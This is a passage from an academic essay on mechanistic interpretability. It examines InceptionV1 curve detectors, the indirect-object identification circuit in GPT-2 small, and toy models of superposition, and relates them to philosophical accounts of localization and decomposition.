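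The group's main example was a family of ten neurons in the fifth layer, known as 3b. These neurons respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. Nobody had trained the network to detect curves. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues expected to understand these neurons in a week but spent months on the work, published as *Curve Detectors* (2020). They wanted to show that the neurons respond to curves themselves rather than to something that tends to accompany curves, respond to many kinds of curve, and have no unrelated second function.

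One method was feature visualization, in which a program adjusts an image until a chosen neuron fires as strongly as possible. The result was always a curve, even when the researchers also optimized for variety among the images. Everything in such an image is there because it raised the neuron's activation, so the curves cannot merely be correlated with some other property that activates the neuron.

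An image made to excite a neuron as much as possible may not show how the neuron responds to ordinary photographs. Cammarata therefore sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing how strongly neuron 379 had responded to them. His categories were curves in the expected orientation, imperfect curves, images without a curve, and curves turned more than 45 degrees from the expected orientation. The labels matched the activations well at the extremes, where the patches that excited the neuron most contained curves in the expected orientation and those that inhibited it most contained curves facing another way.

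The results for weak activations were less clear. The neuron fired in only 11% of cases, and mostly weakly. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of its average activation, and the other 45% came from images that Cammarata had put in other categories. *Curve Detectors* attributes this 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that made the neuron misfire.

To support this, the researchers examined why particular patches excited the neuron. Each term in a neuron's weighted sum shows how much one earlier neuron contributed. Turning these contributions back into pictures revealed faint curves that Cammarata had overlooked. It also showed that clocks, which were common among the images that excited the neuron most, did so because of their curved outlines. The explanation is plausible, but it is somewhat circular to use the neuron's own inputs to correct the labels that were supposed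 to test it.

The other two tests did not depend on labels:

- *Rotation.* The researchers took photographs that excited one detector and turned them. As that detector stopped firing, the one for the next orientation started.
- *Synthetic stimuli.* They drew curves of every orientation and many radii. The best drawings raised a neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, and changing colour or brightness made little difference. They also drew angles. These had some effect when one arm lined up with the preferred curve, and the effect grew as the researchers rounded off the corner.

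The drawings also exposed weaknesses in the detectors. Barely visible changes in orientation or radius could shift the activation by several standard deviations. The detectors also respond to small lines perpendicular to the curve, and the researchers gave several possible explanations without favouring one. The ten neurons leave gaps in the range of orientations, and neurons that respond to two orientations at once help to fill them. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) found more curve detectors for these gaps using a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to pick out features. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that both the neurons and sparse autoencoder features break up a single continuous representation of orientation.

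Altogether, this is much stronger evidence than Radford and colleagues had for the sentiment neuron, but most of it concerns what makes the neurons fire. Whether the network uses them is a separate question, as the work on sentiment showed. To answer it, the group examined the weights.

### From edges to curves

*Visualizing Weights* (2021), another article from the project, likens a network's weights to a compiled program, which a person can run but cannot easily read. To read them, one first needs to know what the neurons at both ends of a connection respond to. The weights between them then show how the later neuron builds its response. For curves, the sequence runs through five layers:

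1. Neurons in the first layer include Gabor filters, which respond to a short edge at a particular angle.
2. Neurons in the second layer combine Gabor filters of similar orientation into the beginnings of lines. Some take input from pairs of filters with light and dark reversed, so they respond whichever side of the edge is darker.
3. The third layer has neurons for longer lines and for very small curves.
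4. The fourth layer has early curve detectors, built from lines that lie along the tangents of the curve. Besides their preferred orientation, they respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way.
5. The ten detectors in 3b combine lines and early curves. An early detector with the same orientation has strong positive weights at each point along the curve, while one with the opposite orientation has negative weights there.

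The negative weights in the last step probably help explain why the ten detectors, unlike the early ones, do not respond to curves facing the wrong way.

The ten detectors are nearly copies of one another, so one description covers them all. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) expresses this as f(g·x) = g·f(x), where x is an image, f(x) is the list of the ten activations and g is a rotation. Rotating the image by a tenth of a full turn has roughly the same effect as moving every activation one place along the list. The grids of weights rotate with the detectors. Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter estimates that such symmetries reduce what one has to understand by a factor of about 50.

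In the next layer, neurons that detect circles, spirals and curved surfaces take input from the curve detectors and combine it as one would expect. This is evidence that the network uses the detectors, although it doesn't show how much the final classification depends on them. Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in three other image classifiers (AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network), but they called their evidence for similar features across networks anecdotal.

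Their account leaves out the many weaker connections, whose role the group did not understand. The grids in *Zoom In* also merge two successive sets of weights and ignore the simple function between them. The clearest illustration of how early curves connect to later ones, in the article on equivariance, uses four detectors that the researchers chose for their clean weights and even spacing.

### Rebuilding the detectors by hand

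A pattern found in thousands of weights may not matter. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) therefore tested their description of curve detectors by trying to build the detectors from it. Olah made the first version and Cammarata extended it. They started with a blank network and set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers by hand. According to Shah, this involved around 50,000 parameters, and one author chose the values without looking at the original network.

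The researchers then showed synthetic curves to both sets of detectors. *Curve Circuits* reports that the artificial neurons "approximate the natural ones" over a range of radii and orientations, and *Zoom In* had earlier described the hand-set weights as significantly mimicking the originals. So the two sets responded in closely similar patterns, but not identically. The match was also limited to simple images. Shah notes that the artificial detectors, unlike the trained ones, could not handle varied colours and textures.

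The test shows that the proposed steps are enough to detect curves in simple images. If the researchers had missed an essential step or misread the direction of an important influence, the hand-built network should have failed. Reading the weights alone can't show that the steps are enough, because a plausible explanation based on a few large weights may depend on hundreds of others it omits.

The test is weaker evidence about how InceptionV1 itself detects curves. Two networks can respond alike for different reasons, so we need the trained network's weights to establish that it uses this particular method. The failure on colours and textures shows that the trained detectors do something the reconstruction left out, perhaps through the weaker connections. The match on drawings of curves also doesn't show how replacing the trained detectors with the artificial ones would affect the classifier's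 answers.

### Direct and complex localization together

Whether this case is direct or complex localization depends on the capacity in question. The group assigned the job of detecting curves of one orientation to a single neuron, which is direct localization, though of a far smaller capacity than judging sentiment or recalling facts. If the capacity is classifying images, detecting a curve is one subtask among many, and the circuit is an example of complex localization. Different neurons detect edges, lines, early curves and full curves, and each layer passes its results to the next.

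The two stages also depend on each other. Direct localization does not explain how a part works, but here the researchers could find out by looking at the previous layer, which contained more neurons with simple tasks. They could repeat this step back to the pixels. The circuit consists of many direct localizations joined by weights, so as an explanation it is only as good as the descriptions of the individual neurons.

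The dates do not show that localization came before the study of integrated systems either. In 2018, Olah noticed that the curve neurons form a family and began trying to explain neurons through their weights. *Zoom In* presented both the detectors and the circuit in March 2020. The later articles did appear in the order one would expect from Bechtel and Richardson, with *Curve Detectors* describing what the neurons respond to and *Curve Circuits* then describing how the network builds them. But the researchers moved from one to the other because they wanted to know more, not because localization in single neurons had failed.

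The circuit has not reached the third stage, integration. One can describe each detector's task without describing the rest of the network, and no later layer acts on an earlier one. Another circuit in *Zoom In* comes closer. InceptionV1 has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right, which run in parallel through three layers and inhibit each other at each step. Later neurons combine the two and respond to a head facing either way. The inhibition sharpens the contrast between the pathways, an effect that a list of the parts would not explain. This is still a feedforward system with some cross-connections, however, because a neuron can inhibit others only by sending a negative input to later layers.

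The curve circuit also seems to be roughly what is called nearly decomposable, with strong weights between a few families of neurons and weak ones elsewhere. But this impression comes from the largest weights, and many small weights can add up to a large effect. The problem with colours and textures is a reason not to dismiss the small weights.

So far, the case fits the retracing reading better than the restoration reading, because the researchers divided a capacity into smaller tasks and kept the same kind of part throughout. It gives little support to the idea that a field must exhaust direct localization before moving on.

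### Neurons with several unrelated tasks

Neurons become harder to describe in later layers. Neuron 406 in layer 4a, just after the curve detectors, seemed to detect upward-facing curves, with puzzling responses at two other angles. Photographs suggested that it detects the tops of cups and pans seen from the side. *Curve Detectors* uses this neuron to illustrate how subjective such descriptions can be, although its function can still be stated.

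The researchers could find no single task for some other neurons. Olah and colleagues describe neuron 55 in layer 4e, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualization gave no sign that these images share a subtle property, such as a pair of round shapes. It showed that eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts each excite the neuron separately. The researchers called such neurons polysemantic because they respond to several unrelated things.

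This failure differs from that of the sentiment neuron, whose task was clear enough but whose information was also carried by many other units. Neuron 55 is a well-defined part, and researchers can measure its activation and read its weights, but they cannot assign it one task. It responds to three things, and when it fires, neither its activation nor its outgoing weights show which of the three it is responding to.

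Polysemantic neurons are a worse problem in circuits. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, that single connection could represent 25 relationships, which a researcher cannot examine separately. The method used to study the curve circuit requires a description of the neuron at each end of a connection, so it is much less useful where polysemantic neurons are common. The group considered these neurons a major challenge to its whole programme.

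It also found a case where the network goes from a neuron with one meaning to neurons with several. A neuron in layer 4c detects cars by combining wheels at the bottom with windows at the top. The next layer has no such neuron and instead spreads the information about cars over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The group called this superposition and explained it as a way of saving neurons. The mixing can't be due to an inability to tell cars from dogs, because the network had already done so one layer earlier.

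Olah and colleagues hoped to "unfold" trained networks so that each feature had its own neuron, or to train networks without polysemantic neurons. They had also defined features as directions, which may combine several neurons, and said these combinations could be more useful than single neurons when the single neurons are polysemantic. They could therefore stop treating a particular neuron as a component of the network and still expect to find some direction with a single task.

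## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Attention heads are larger than neurons, and researchers can study them without working out what any single neuron represents. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used heads to explain how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They concentrated on heads because the task requires moving information between positions in the text. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. The paper appeared nine months after the single-site claim about facts.

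The task is called indirect object identification. One way to solve it is to list the names in the sentence, cross out any that appears twice and give the one left. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by its logits, the numbers it gives to possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities. The logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated name averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The right name had the higher logit on 99.3% of the prompts.

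The model gave the correct name an average probability of only 49%, because it also assigned some probability to continuations other than the two names. The logit difference ignores those continuations, so the study covers how the model selects between the two names, not how it predicts that a name should come next.

### Path patching

Ablating a head changes the input of every component after it. If the answer gets worse, the head may have affected the output directly or through other heads. According to Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, philosophers who define causes by interventions call X a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, applies roughly this idea to attention heads. It uses a second prompt with the same sentence structure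 but three unrelated names, so that no name repeats. To test the path from a sender head to a receiver, the researchers proceed as follows:

1. They run the model on both prompts and record the output of every head.
2. They run the original prompt again, giving the sender its output from the second prompt and freezing all other heads at their original outputs. The MLPs compute as usual. They record what the receiver would now take in.
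3. They run the original prompt a last time, give the receiver this recorded input and let everything after it compute normally. The fall in the logit difference shows how much the answer depends on the path.

The other heads are frozen in the second step, so the sender can't affect the receiver through them. Causal tracing, by contrast, restores a state and lets all later components respond.

The receiver can be the model's final output or a head's query, key or value input. A head computes a query from the current position, and a key and a value from each position it can attend to. It attends most to positions whose keys match the query and copies information from their values. Patching the three inputs separately shows whether and how one head influences another.

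### Copying, suppressing and detecting

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output and found three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0) that directly raised the logit difference. At the end of the prompt, these Name Mover heads gave the right name an average of 59% of their attention. To check that the heads copy whatever they attend to, the researchers passed names through the heads' weights. The input name was among the top five output tokens in over 95% of cases, against less than 20% for an average head. This test is separate from the one that identified the heads, so it independently supports the claim that they copy names.

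The next step was to find what makes the Name Movers attend to Mary rather than John. Patching the paths to their queries revealed four heads in layers 7 and 8, the S-Inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, John). They attend to the second "John" and write a signal at the end of the prompt that turns the Name Movers away from him. The signal carries both the repeated name and the position where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in signals from altered sentences, and found that

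logit difference ≈ 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T.

P is 1 if the position signal is intact and −1 if it is inverted. T is 1 if the name signal is intact, 0 if it comes from an unrelated name and −1 if it is inverted. With both inverted, the logit difference was −3.16, so John's logit exceeded Mary's by almost as much as Mary's had originally exceeded John's. Position matters more than the name, so the heads mainly pass on a position in the text.

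The pointer comes from earlier heads that detect the repeated name. Duplicate Token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads attend from the second "John" to the word after the first one. They can find that word because Previous Token heads have recorded there that "John" came just before it. Altering the position information in the outputs of the Duplicate Token and Induction heads had at least 88% of the effect of altering the S-Inhibition heads directly. Changing the names but keeping the positions had less than 8% of that effect.

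The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Layers | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | 3 | 0, 3 | Detect an earlier occurrence of the same name |
| Previous Token | 2 | 2, 4 | Record which word came just before |
| Induction | 4 | 5, 6 | Detect the repetition by way of the word after the first occurrence |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | 7, 8 | Turn the Name Movers away from the repeated name |
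| Name Mover | 3 | 9, 10 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | 10, 11 | Lower the score of the names they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | 9–11 | Take over copying when the Name Movers are missing |

If the model relies on detecting repetition, repeating Mary's name should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked John above Mary 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentences were about John instead, the rate was 0.4%. They admitted that someone could have found such examples without knowing about the circuit.

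*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) later confirmed the link between suppressing and copying by a different method. It ranked the inputs to the Name Movers by strength, and the S-Inhibition heads came first for queries but only tenth for keys.

### Opposing heads and backup heads

Two of the 26 heads, the Negative Name Movers, work against the correct answer. They attend to names much as the Name Movers do, but lower the score of whatever they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated that this hedging protects the model from high loss in training when it gives a wrong answer high probability.

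The researchers found the backup heads while checking for missing Name Movers. When they ablated all three Name Movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated path patching on the ablated model and found other heads affecting the output, including one Negative Name Mover that now favoured the right name. They selected eight heads that belonged to no other class and whose effect exceeded 2%, a cut-off they called arbitrary. Of the eight, four resemble Name Movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours the first "John" and one attends to the second. The researchers guessed that the backups result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network.

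At least two of the eight heads can't be responding to the loss of the Name Movers, because they never receive the Name Movers' output. They are in layer 9, as are two of the Name Movers, and the third Name Mover is in a later layer. All heads in a layer read the stream before any of them writes to it. Ablating the Name Movers can still change these two heads' influence on the final scores, because the model rescales the stream before computing its logits, but it can't change what the two heads write.

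In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the eight heads again. Removing the Name Movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29 on their prompts, while the backup heads' direct contribution roughly tripled to 1.68. When they held the backup heads at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. The backups' increased activity therefore helps maintain the logit difference, although they already contribute something in the intact model.

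It is less clear that any head switches on in response to an ablation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) weakened the relevant signal in steps instead of deleting it. Their intervention could reach ten heads in this circuit. Seven contributed proportionally more as the signal weakened, and three did not fit this pattern. On Ahmad and colleagues' account, the seven always follow the same rule, and an ablation shows the rule's output when the signal is gone. Gong and colleagues likewise found that the backups' response grew with each Name Mover they removed. However, most of Ahmad and colleagues' evidence comes from larger models judging whether statements are true.

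### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. F(M) is the average logit difference of the whole model M, and F(C) is the average when they ablate every head outside the circuit C. They ablated a head by replacing its output with its average output over prompts that use the same template and three unrelated names. This removes information about which name repeats but preserves the grammar.

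*Faithfulness* requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model. The gap between their scores, |F(M) − F(C)|, was 0.46, or 13% of the model's 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance. The circuit includes each head only at the positions where it performs its function, and these make up 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

*Completeness* requires the circuit and the model to remain similar when both lose the same heads. For every set K of heads in the circuit, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small. If a model has two copies of a mechanism and the circuit includes only one, the circuit passes the faithfulness test, but removing that copy disables the circuit while the model still has the other. The differences were small when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes. When they searched for sets that would make the difference large, it reached 3.09,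 or 87% of the original logit difference. The sets they found mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not interpret them.

*Minimality* requires that for each head v there is a set K of other heads such that removing v after K noticeably changes the score. Every head passed, with a change of at least 1% of the original logit difference, but some barely did. For example, removing either of two backup heads lowered the score from 0.45 to 0.41. Increases also count. Removing the third Name Mover after the other two raised the score from 1.91 to 2.11.

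Of the three results, the 87% figure is the weakest evidence that the explanation is right. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or Negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit did. Wang and colleagues could more easily show that the simpler circuit was incomplete, but their targeted search found both circuits incomplete to about the same degree.

The choice of backup heads could also be improved. Gong and colleagues compared how circuits and the full model respond to losing the Name Movers. The difference was 0.47 for a circuit without backups and 0.30 for the published circuit. It fell to 0.24 when they replaced the published backups with eight heads chosen by how much their importance grew after the Name Movers were removed.

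These scores don't measure the MLPs' contribution, because the MLPs were left active throughout. Removing every MLP after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1, and removing only the first also reversed its sign. The circuit thus explains how heads route information between positions, but the original study left the MLPs' contribution unexplained.

### How the score depends on the method

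Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the faithfulness test with small changes. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated individual connections at the positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%. A score above 100% means the circuit gives the right name a larger advantage over the wrong one than the full model does. Scores were lower when they replaced outputs with those from another prompt rather than with averages, and also when they ablated at every position.

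The score also depends on when the averaging is done. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before computing a percentage, but computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives substantially higher scores. Scores also varied widely between prompts, with the middle half spread over as much as 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single prompts.

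Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method partly defines the task. If researchers set outputs to zero, the circuit must include whatever makes the model expect a name. If they instead replace outputs with averages from similar sentences, the averages retain that information, and the circuit only has to choose between the names. The 87% therefore applies to one version of the task, and Wang and colleagues might have found a different circuit with another version.

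### The same heads in other tasks

The claim that an attention head does a particular job is more credible if the head does the same job in other tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) reproduced the circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium, then studied a task in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and gives the colour of one of them. Among the most important 2% of heads for each task, 25 of 32 (78%) were common to both. The tasks share the heads that detect repetition and those that copy the answer. Between these two steps, the colour task uses three heads that collect information about the question and direct the copying heads towards the right object, whereas the indirect-object task uses inhibition heads to direct them away from the wrong name.

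The inhibition heads were also active in the colour task, but they spread their signal over several colours, both correct and incorrect. GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of these questions correctly. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to behave as they do in the name task, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the later heads changed as expected from the original circuit. This is good evidence that suppressing and copying form a unit that works on more than names. But the size of the overlap depends on the 2% threshold, and the two tasks are similar, since both require copying one item from a short list.

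Heads that do the same thing may also affect the answer differently. GPT-2 Medium has a negative head that attends only to the second "John". It helps the right answer by lowering John's score, and it is the most important head for the task. The Negative Name Movers in GPT-2 small also attend to "Mary", the right answer, and so make it less likely.

The circuit does not carry over unchanged to other prompts or models. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports that when Nainani and colleagues varied the prompts, the model reused the circuit with additional input connections. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) examined the name task in three models with about one billion parameters, where heads of the same types divide the work differently. In one model, ablating the heads that looked like Name Movers improved accuracy by 7 percentage points,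 while ablating them together with the inhibition heads lowered it by 53 points. A head's attention pattern is therefore not enough to show that a model needs that head.

### The model's mistakes

An explanation of how a model chooses between names should also cover its wrong choices. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the published circuit does. GPT-2 small wrongly picked the repeated name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. Under mean ablation, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong, and gave the right answer on the rest. The gap remained when they compared errors with correct answers in which the model had equally low confidence.

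They then searched for omitted heads that would reproduce the errors. Restoring 63 more head-position combinations raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.4 points. Random additions of the same structure reached at most 41.3%.

The larger circuit reproduced 137 of the model's errors that the original circuit had missed. Many of them began with the object being given. Some heads omitted from the original circuit carry information about the object to the S-Inhibition heads, which then fail to steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name. In 107 of the 137 errors, replacing this information with information about a "snack" restored the right name. When Zhang and colleagues held the S-Inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of these corrections disappeared. So the S-Inhibition heads respond to the object as well as to repetition.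 In Simon's terms, the original circuit's interactions with the rest of the model are weak enough to ignore on most prompts, but they account for many of the model's mistakes.

### How far each head's task can be stated alone

The indirect-object circuit is the clearest case of complex localization in a language model. Wang and colleagues divided one capacity into detecting, suppressing and copying, assigned each to different heads, and showed that the heads pass their results forward. Radford and colleagues chose the sentiment neuron because it tracked sentiment, but Wang and colleagues did not have to choose heads this way because heads are already parts of the architecture. Their use of heads was also not a response to a failed localization in neurons. The case supports the retracing reading, although the circuit's scores apply to a narrow task and a particular way of testing.

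A Name Mover copies the name it attends to, so we can describe its task without mentioning any other head. This is harder for an S-Inhibition head, whose signal suppresses a name only because of how the Name Movers respond to it. We can't fully describe the backup heads without mentioning other heads. Some of them copy names whether or not the Name Movers are present, but how much they contribute depends on what the Name Movers have already done. Even if Ahmad and colleagues are right that a backup head follows a fixed rule, that rule includes another component's output.

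The dependence is large enough to mislead anyone who studies the heads one at a time. Gong and colleagues found that ablating the Name Movers and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The heads still have first-order independence in Bechtel's sense, since one can still say that they copy names. But even though signals run only forward, from earlier heads to later ones, the importance of one head depends on which others are working.

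## Superposition and the move from neurons to directions

Wang and colleagues avoided the problem of polysemantic neurons, which Olah and colleagues had attributed to superposition, by working with attention heads. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) traces the idea of superposition, which is older than the name, to studies of word embeddings by Goh in 2016 and by Arora and colleagues in 2018. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) were the first to show it clearly in a network. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, they trained networks small enough to inspect completely.

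According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, so a reading along one feature's direction also picks up traces of others. This interference is small when few features are present at a time.

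### The toy model

Without a list of a real network's true features, researchers can't check how many of them it represents. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by defining the features themselves. Their input x is a list of n numbers, each standing for one feature, such as a floppy ear in a picture. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and is otherwise a random value between 0 and 1.

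The network squeezes these n numbers into a hidden layer with only m dimensions, h = Wx, and then tries to recover them:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Column i of W is the direction for feature i, and the network uses the same column to read the feature back. The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the overlap between the directions for features i and j, so it gives how much of feature j leaks into the reading of feature i. The constants in b can cancel small leaks. Training minimizes the squared errors (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², each multiplied by an importance Iᵢ, since some features matter more to a task than others.

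In one experiment, a network had to compress 20 features into five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always present, the network gave each of the five most important features its own dimension and dropped the other 15. As the features became rarer, the less important ones began to share dimensions, and eventually all of them did. The same network without the ReLU never represented more than five features, however rare they were.

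The ReLU removes negative leaks. If two features point in opposite directions, the presence of one pushes the other's reading below zero. The ReLU sets that negative reading to zero, which is correct whenever the other feature is absent. A negative constant in b lets the ReLU remove small positive leaks too, but it also shrinks the readings of features that are present.

### Two features in one dimension

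The trade-off is easy to calculate for two equally important features that must pass through a single dimension. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, and its value when present is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

The network can keep one feature and drop the other, recovering the first perfectly and always outputting the mean of the second, p/2. The dropped feature has mean square p/3, so the expected squared error is its variance, p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4.

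Or it can give the two features opposite directions, with W = (1, −1) and b = 0. The hidden value is then x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If the first feature is 0.7 and the second is absent, the outputs are 0.7 and 0, both correct. If the features are 0.7 and 0.4, the hidden value is 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0. Both are wrong by 0.4, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two such values averages 1/6. Both features are present with probability p², and both outputs are then wrong, so the expected loss is p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3.

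| p | Cost of keeping one feature | Cost of opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.098 | 0.270 |
| 4/7 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

The losses are equal at p = 4/7, and sharing gives the lower loss below that. The difference is large for rare features, because dropping a feature causes an error nearly every time it appears, while sharing causes one only when both features appear together.

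The crossing point depends on the features' relative importance. If errors on the second feature count only a tenth as much, dropping it adds little to the loss, and sharing the dimension gives a lower loss only when p is below 0.16. If the second feature is much more important than the first, the dimension should represent the second feature instead. Elhage and colleagues found all these outcomes when they trained networks of this size, and the boundaries between them were abrupt.

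The calculation compares fixed arrangements, but training can also produce others. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind found one in which both features point in the same direction and the network outputs their average for each. In the example above, the loss is exactly the same as when the network keeps only one feature.

How well a feature can be recovered also depends on the method used to read the hidden layer. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a version in which two features are each either on or off. With a ReLU, the recovery of both features becomes nearly perfect as they get rarer, while the best reading without one captures only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A linear classifier could therefore score poorly on a feature that the next layer reads well.

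### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

With more features the arrangements become more elaborate. Elhage and colleagues passed 400 equally important features through 30 dimensions and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature received:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. A feature at right angles to all others has D = 1. A feature in an opposite pair has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.

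The fractions clustered around a few values, each corresponding to a geometric figure. Besides opposite pairs, there were triangles (three features in two dimensions, D = 2/3), tetrahedra (four in three, 3/4), pentagons (five in two, 2/5) and square antiprisms (eight in three, 3/8). In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by about 0.31. *Math for AI safety* (2026) shows that if two neighbouring features are both fully on, each reads as 1.31 instead of 1. Triangles can fail more badly, because if all three features are equally strong, their directions cancel and the hidden layer is zero, just as it would be with no features. As Shi and colleagues note, nothing later in the network can distinguish the two cases.

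These figures tend to lie at right angles to one another, so features in different figures don't interfere. Grouping the features by figure gives WᵀW the block pattern of Simon's table for a nearly decomposable system, with zeros outside the blocks.

Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat geometry was partly a peculiarity of their toy model, and later work supports this. According to Shi and colleagues, a toy model with a different training objective forms one large block where the original forms many small figures. The geometry also depends on how features relate to each other. In the original model, features that occur together tend to get separate dimensions, while features that never occur together tend to point in opposite directions. When two features always occur together and there is too little room to represent them separately, the network may keep a single direction for their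 sum. Even in a toy model, then, a direction need not stand for exactly one of the features that the researchers put in.

### What the hypothesis did for localization

Elhage and colleagues suggest that a network with superposition noisily simulates a larger one in which every feature has its own neuron. On this account, neuron 55 in InceptionV1 is where three parts with one function each overlap, rather than a single part with three functions. If so, researchers were wrong to treat neurons as the network's parts, and the parts to look for are directions.

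The hypothesis also explains why individual neurons could sometimes be interpreted. In the first toy model, nothing makes features line up with neurons, because rotating the hidden layer and adjusting the weights to match leaves every output unchanged. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer, sufficiently common features did line up with neurons. With ten features and five neurons, every neuron carried a single feature when features were present at least half the time, and every neuron was polysemantic when they were present 8% of the time or less. In between, the layer contained both kinds of neuron. Edges and curves are common in photographs, so an early neuron may well represent just one of them, whereas a rarer feature such as a cat's leg is more likely to share a neuron with others.

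This is the clearest support so far for the restoration reading. Neurons had failed as parts, so researchers replaced them with directions, each of which again had one task. Olah and colleagues had already allowed for such directions in 2020, so the change was less abrupt than it sounds.

Feature directions are harder to find than neurons because nothing in a network's design shows which of the infinitely many possible directions are features. Elhage and colleagues used a working definition of a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, which they admitted was slightly circular. Dictionary learning, a later method for finding these directions, has to infer them from the network's activations.

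A list of directions also doesn't by itself explain how a network computes. In a further experiment, 40 neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 features, which would take 200 neurons if each feature had its own pair. When the features were rare, training produced networks in which every neuron took part in several computations. In one recurring pattern, a neuron carries two features at very unequal strengths, so that one interferes with the other's output, and a second neuron suppresses the interference. The second neuron's role can be understood only by knowing about this side effect of the first. The features are still separate, but the neurons that compute their absolute values begin to look like an integrated system.

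A similar difficulty affects the connections between features, because some of the weights between them result from interference. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) examine these weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They consider them a central obstacle to explaining a model as a whole, and they turned to explaining one prompt at a time mainly to avoid them.

### Evidence from larger networks

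Elhage and colleagues compared their toy model with what researchers already knew about real networks. Real networks contain polysemantic neurons, often alongside neurons with one meaning. Polysemantic neurons are more common in the later layers of InceptionV1, where features are presumably rarer, and very common in the first MLP layer of language models. These observations fit the superposition hypothesis, but it was partly designed to explain them, so they support it only weakly.

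*Representational Capacity* (2026) makes the stronger claim that dictionary learning has provided direct evidence of superposition. It argues that dictionary learning finds more feature directions than there are dimensions, so the directions must overlap. But researchers choose the dictionary's size in advance, and any dictionary with more entries than dimensions contains overlapping directions, whatever the network does. The argument works only if the network itself represents those entries as separate features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis.

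A more demanding test is whether superposition can predict how a model's error changes with its size. Liu and colleagues (2025), as described by Shi and colleagues, argued that when most features share dimensions, error should fall in proportion to 1/m, where m is the model's width. They fitted a curve to openly available language models and found that 1/m had an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. Few other results in this area compare a numerical prediction from superposition with a measurement in real models. However, Liu and colleagues counted each token as one feature and looked for superposition only in the final step, where the model turns activations into predictions, so something else in the earlier layers could produce the same curve.

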